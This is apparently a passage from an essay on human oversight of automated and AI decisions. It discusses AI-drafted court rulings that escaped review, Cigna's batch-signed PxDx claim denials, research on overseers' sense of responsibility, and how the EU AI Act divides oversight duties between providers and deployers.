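Skipped reviews let more errors through when the first stage is careless. Suppose 20% of drafts contain an error and review catches 90% of those errors, so 2% of final rulings are wrong. If one draft in twenty skips review, the error rate rises to 2.9%. If a more careful first stage made errors in only 5% of drafts, the same lapse would raise the final error rate from 0.5% to about 0.7%.

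Neither judge reports what the clerk or the intern expected the review to catch. The clerk and intern may have taken less care because others would check the draft, or they may have trusted the AI. Early drafts are also allowed to be rough, and polishing every one as if nobody else would read it would waste effort. The judges' letters are dated a day apart and describe the missed review in nearly the same words, so they may not be independent accounts.

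Both judges say they took appropriate action over the staff member's conduct, but neither says what that action was or mentions any penalty for himself. Senator Grassley argues in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* that a judge can't blame a clerk, just as a lawyer can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a junior colleague.

The Mississippi judge has since added two checks. A second clerk now reviews every draft independently before the judge sees it, and the final draft must come with a printout of every case it cites. The second clerk gives the first clerk one more person to rely on to catch mistakes. The printouts are more promising, because they make part of the first clerk's work visible and nobody can print a case that doesn't exist. However, they will only prevent misdescriptions of real cases if someone reads them.

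### Denials that doctors signed in batches

In the legal cases, people failed to do a check they thought was important, but the American health insurer Cigna seems to have designed a process in which the check took almost no time. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for particular diagnoses. If a claim doesn't match, the system marks it for denial and a company doctor signs off on the denial.

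Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 of these claims. A former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took ten seconds. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of the denials after a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test had confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna's letter, signed by one of its doctors, called the test medically unnecessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

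The list produced this error, and two company doctors could have caught it. Neither has publicly explained what they assumed about the list. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed it, told reporters the list identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. Another former official said the company's lawyers had approved the idea.

Whether a signature after 1.2 seconds shows over-reliance depends on how often the list is wrong, and the reporting gives no error rate. But if doctors did sign without opening the file, the letters gave patients false assurance even when the denial was correct. A patient who sees a doctor's signature will probably think a doctor has considered the case, and so may be less likely to appeal.

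Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and at that rate a wrong denial can be profitable. If every appeal against a wrong denial of a $350 claim succeeds, the insurer still keeps the money in 95% of cases, for an average gain of $332.50 per denial. Each appeal would have to cost it more than $6,650 in handling and penalties before wrong denials lost money overall. In the incentive formula, *L*, the cost of an uncaught error to whoever made it, is negative here. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, regulators and lost customers. Cigna also administers some plans without paying the claims itself, and the savings from denials under those plans go to someone else.

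Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the system exists to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It later called ProPublica's report misleading and said the resulting lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. In court, Cigna argued in its *Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that PxDx had not denied the claims of two of the plaintiffs, and Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

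No court has yet decided who is right. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' claims for denied benefits but allowed some others to proceed, including claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he relied on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. The company's promise of a human check has therefore become a legal risk.

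One of the three remaining named plaintiffs left the case in August 2026. *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) states that this doesn't affect the other two. Later that month, the parties were still questioning witnesses, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the judge to schedule the arguments over whether the case can cover other patients for October 2026 to March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. As of August 2026, the case had led to no penalty for Cigna or its doctors.

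### Why these cases give no failure rate

Courts and reporters wrote about these chains because something went wrong. Suppose 1,000 briefs a year pass from one law firm to another and 1% of them cite an invented case. Journalists could report ten such failures a year, even if briefs handled by a single firm did so twice as often. Finding out whether the second firm made the first less careful would require examining a sample of both kinds of brief, including those that caused no trouble.

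The cases also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. Anyone with access to a legal database can show that a decision doesn't exist. It is much harder to show that a clerk gave a real precedent too much weight, and an error like that might never be discovered.

People who say afterwards that they assumed someone else had checked may be making an excuse. All three lawyers in the Lacey case were facing possible sanctions, and "I thought someone had checked" sounds better than "I didn't bother". Wilner believed them, and some of their admissions were against their own interests, such as the senior lawyer volunteering that he already knew the state bar's guidance on the risks of AI. But he might have skipped the check even without colleagues to rely on, because he was busy with another trial. Even a sincere witness may not know whether trust in colleagues or lack of time mattered more.

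### Feeling responsible and getting the blame

*Don't blame me* reports an experiment on how responsible people feel when a machine limits their choices. The 274 participants monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather, and each time the screen listed six possible actions. A simulated AI left all six available to some participants. For others, it greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Everyone could also reject all the actions. In the last situation every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

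People with only one action available felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. People with one action also made better decisions in the first nine rounds. This is unsurprising, because the AI always left the correct action available in those rounds, and they rejected it only about 3% of the time.

The number of options did not significantly affect how much responsibility participants assigned to the AI's developer. According to the abstract, the same was true of the AI itself, but in the detailed results, ratings of the AI differed significantly between people with one option and people with six. So although overseers felt less responsible themselves, they did not hold the developer significantly more responsible.

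A Cigna doctor facing a batch of 50 denials may have been in a similar position to the participants with one button. But the experiment didn't test whether people who feel less responsible also take less care. The participants' choices had no real consequences, and the experiment measured how they judged themselves, not how an employer or a court would judge them.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) examines those outside judgments. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the system and the companies behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. Public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes, although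 years of reliable automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

Elish's idea of a crumple zone fits some of the people in these cases better than others. The intern in New Jersey was the least powerful person in the chambers, and the judge's letter dwells on the intern's conduct, but the intern chose to break a clear rule. If someone else was responsible for releasing the draft, the intern would be more of a scapegoat for that. In the Lacey case, Wilner avoided creating a crumple zone by penalising the firms. Whether blame is misplaced depends on whether the person had the time, information and authority to prevent the error. In a chain of AI agents, the blame could also fall on a model that did nothing wrong, as happened with Arslan's auditors.

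### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Green argues that the evidence shows people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. As a result, he argues, the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer any objection to a faulty system by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. That person can also take the blame if something goes wrong.

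Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

One reply is that Green's evidence mostly shows oversight failing under poor conditions. *Don't blame me* builds on work by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that overseers can be effective if, among other conditions, they understand the situation and have real power to change the outcome. They would not count it as oversight if the reviewer's only alternative to approving was to do nothing useful. Some of the experiments on human reviewers support this reply. In one, students caught defects that the robot Panda had missed. But the recruiters with the 85% accurate AI did worse than if they had always followed it. An agency can't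 know in advance which result it will get, and that is a reason to ask for evidence first, as Green suggests.

Human involvement can also have purposes other than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes several, including respect for the dignity of the person affected. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want a human to hear their case, even if the human is no more accurate than the machine. This is a good argument for hearings like Nevada's, but it does little to justify a signature from someone who hasn't read the file.

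Johann Laux takes a third position in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated, for example by having several people decide together and by limiting how long they serve. This would add more layers around the overseer, so it could bring back the problem of people relying on one another.

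### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include those that decide who is eligible for public benefits. It divides responsibility between the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. If Nevada's appeals tool operated in Europe, Google would probably be the provider and the state agency the deployer.

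Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that this duty should not fall on providers, or at least not on them alone. A provider controls the design of the screen, but the causes of automation bias also include overseers' motivation and how their organisation works. Even a good on-screen warning about automation bias may not help a doctor whose employer ranks doctors by speed.

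The duty is also hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that proving an overseer relied too much on a system may require knowing the right decision, and often nobody knows it. They suggest that the technical standards now in preparation should refer to current research on how people work with AI. Regulators could partly solve the problem of proof by requiring planted errors with known answers, like those in Yin and colleagues' payment scheme.

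The Act requires two human checks for one use of AI, remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The EU or a member state can waive this requirement by law where it considers it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

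The Act requires two people to check the match separately, but both see the same match and probably the same two photographs, so their errors are likely to be correlated. The Act also doesn't bar the second person from knowing the first one's answer. Even if it did, that might not be enough, since the Sydney nurses almost never did the independent checks their hospital required.

The Act originally applied the duties in both articles from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. During the negotiations, the European Parliament and the member states had each proposed new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as benefits, hiring and biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

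### What the rules ask of the first stage

Articles 14 and 26 mostly concern the reviewer and do little to make the first decision more accurate. A provider might even treat the overseer as a reason to test less, as the EDPS fears. To prevent this, the Act describes oversight as a protection against risks that remain after the provider has met its other obligations. One of those, in Article 15, is to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. This gives the provider a more direct reason to take care over the first decision than the oversight rules do.

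A provider or deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fine is for failing to meet a requirement and doesn't rise automatically with each wrong decision. A provider that has met the accuracy requirement therefore gains little under the Act from halving its remaining errors. Providers must also collect data on how their systems perform in use, so they could learn from reviewers' corrections, depending on what deployers record and share.

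Liability for damage comes closer to putting a price on each error. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026, so a developer may have to compensate people injured by a defective system. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a wrongly withheld benefit. Even where liability applies, moving more of it to the developer may help only under some conditions, according to Obidzinski and Oytana's model.

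Insurance could also reward careful checking. In the theoretical model in *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026), a firm's promise to pay for AI errors it misses becomes more informative to clients when an insurer audits the firm's ability to catch errors, but not when the insurer only supplies more money.

The American rule that Wilner applied works differently from the EU's. A lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law. This duty applies no matter how many colleagues worked on the document, and even if a later reader might catch the mistakes. Wilner made both firms pay, including the one that had written the outline. A developer whose model drafts a benefits ruling makes no such certification, and the referee who signs the ruling has usually never met anyone who tested the model.
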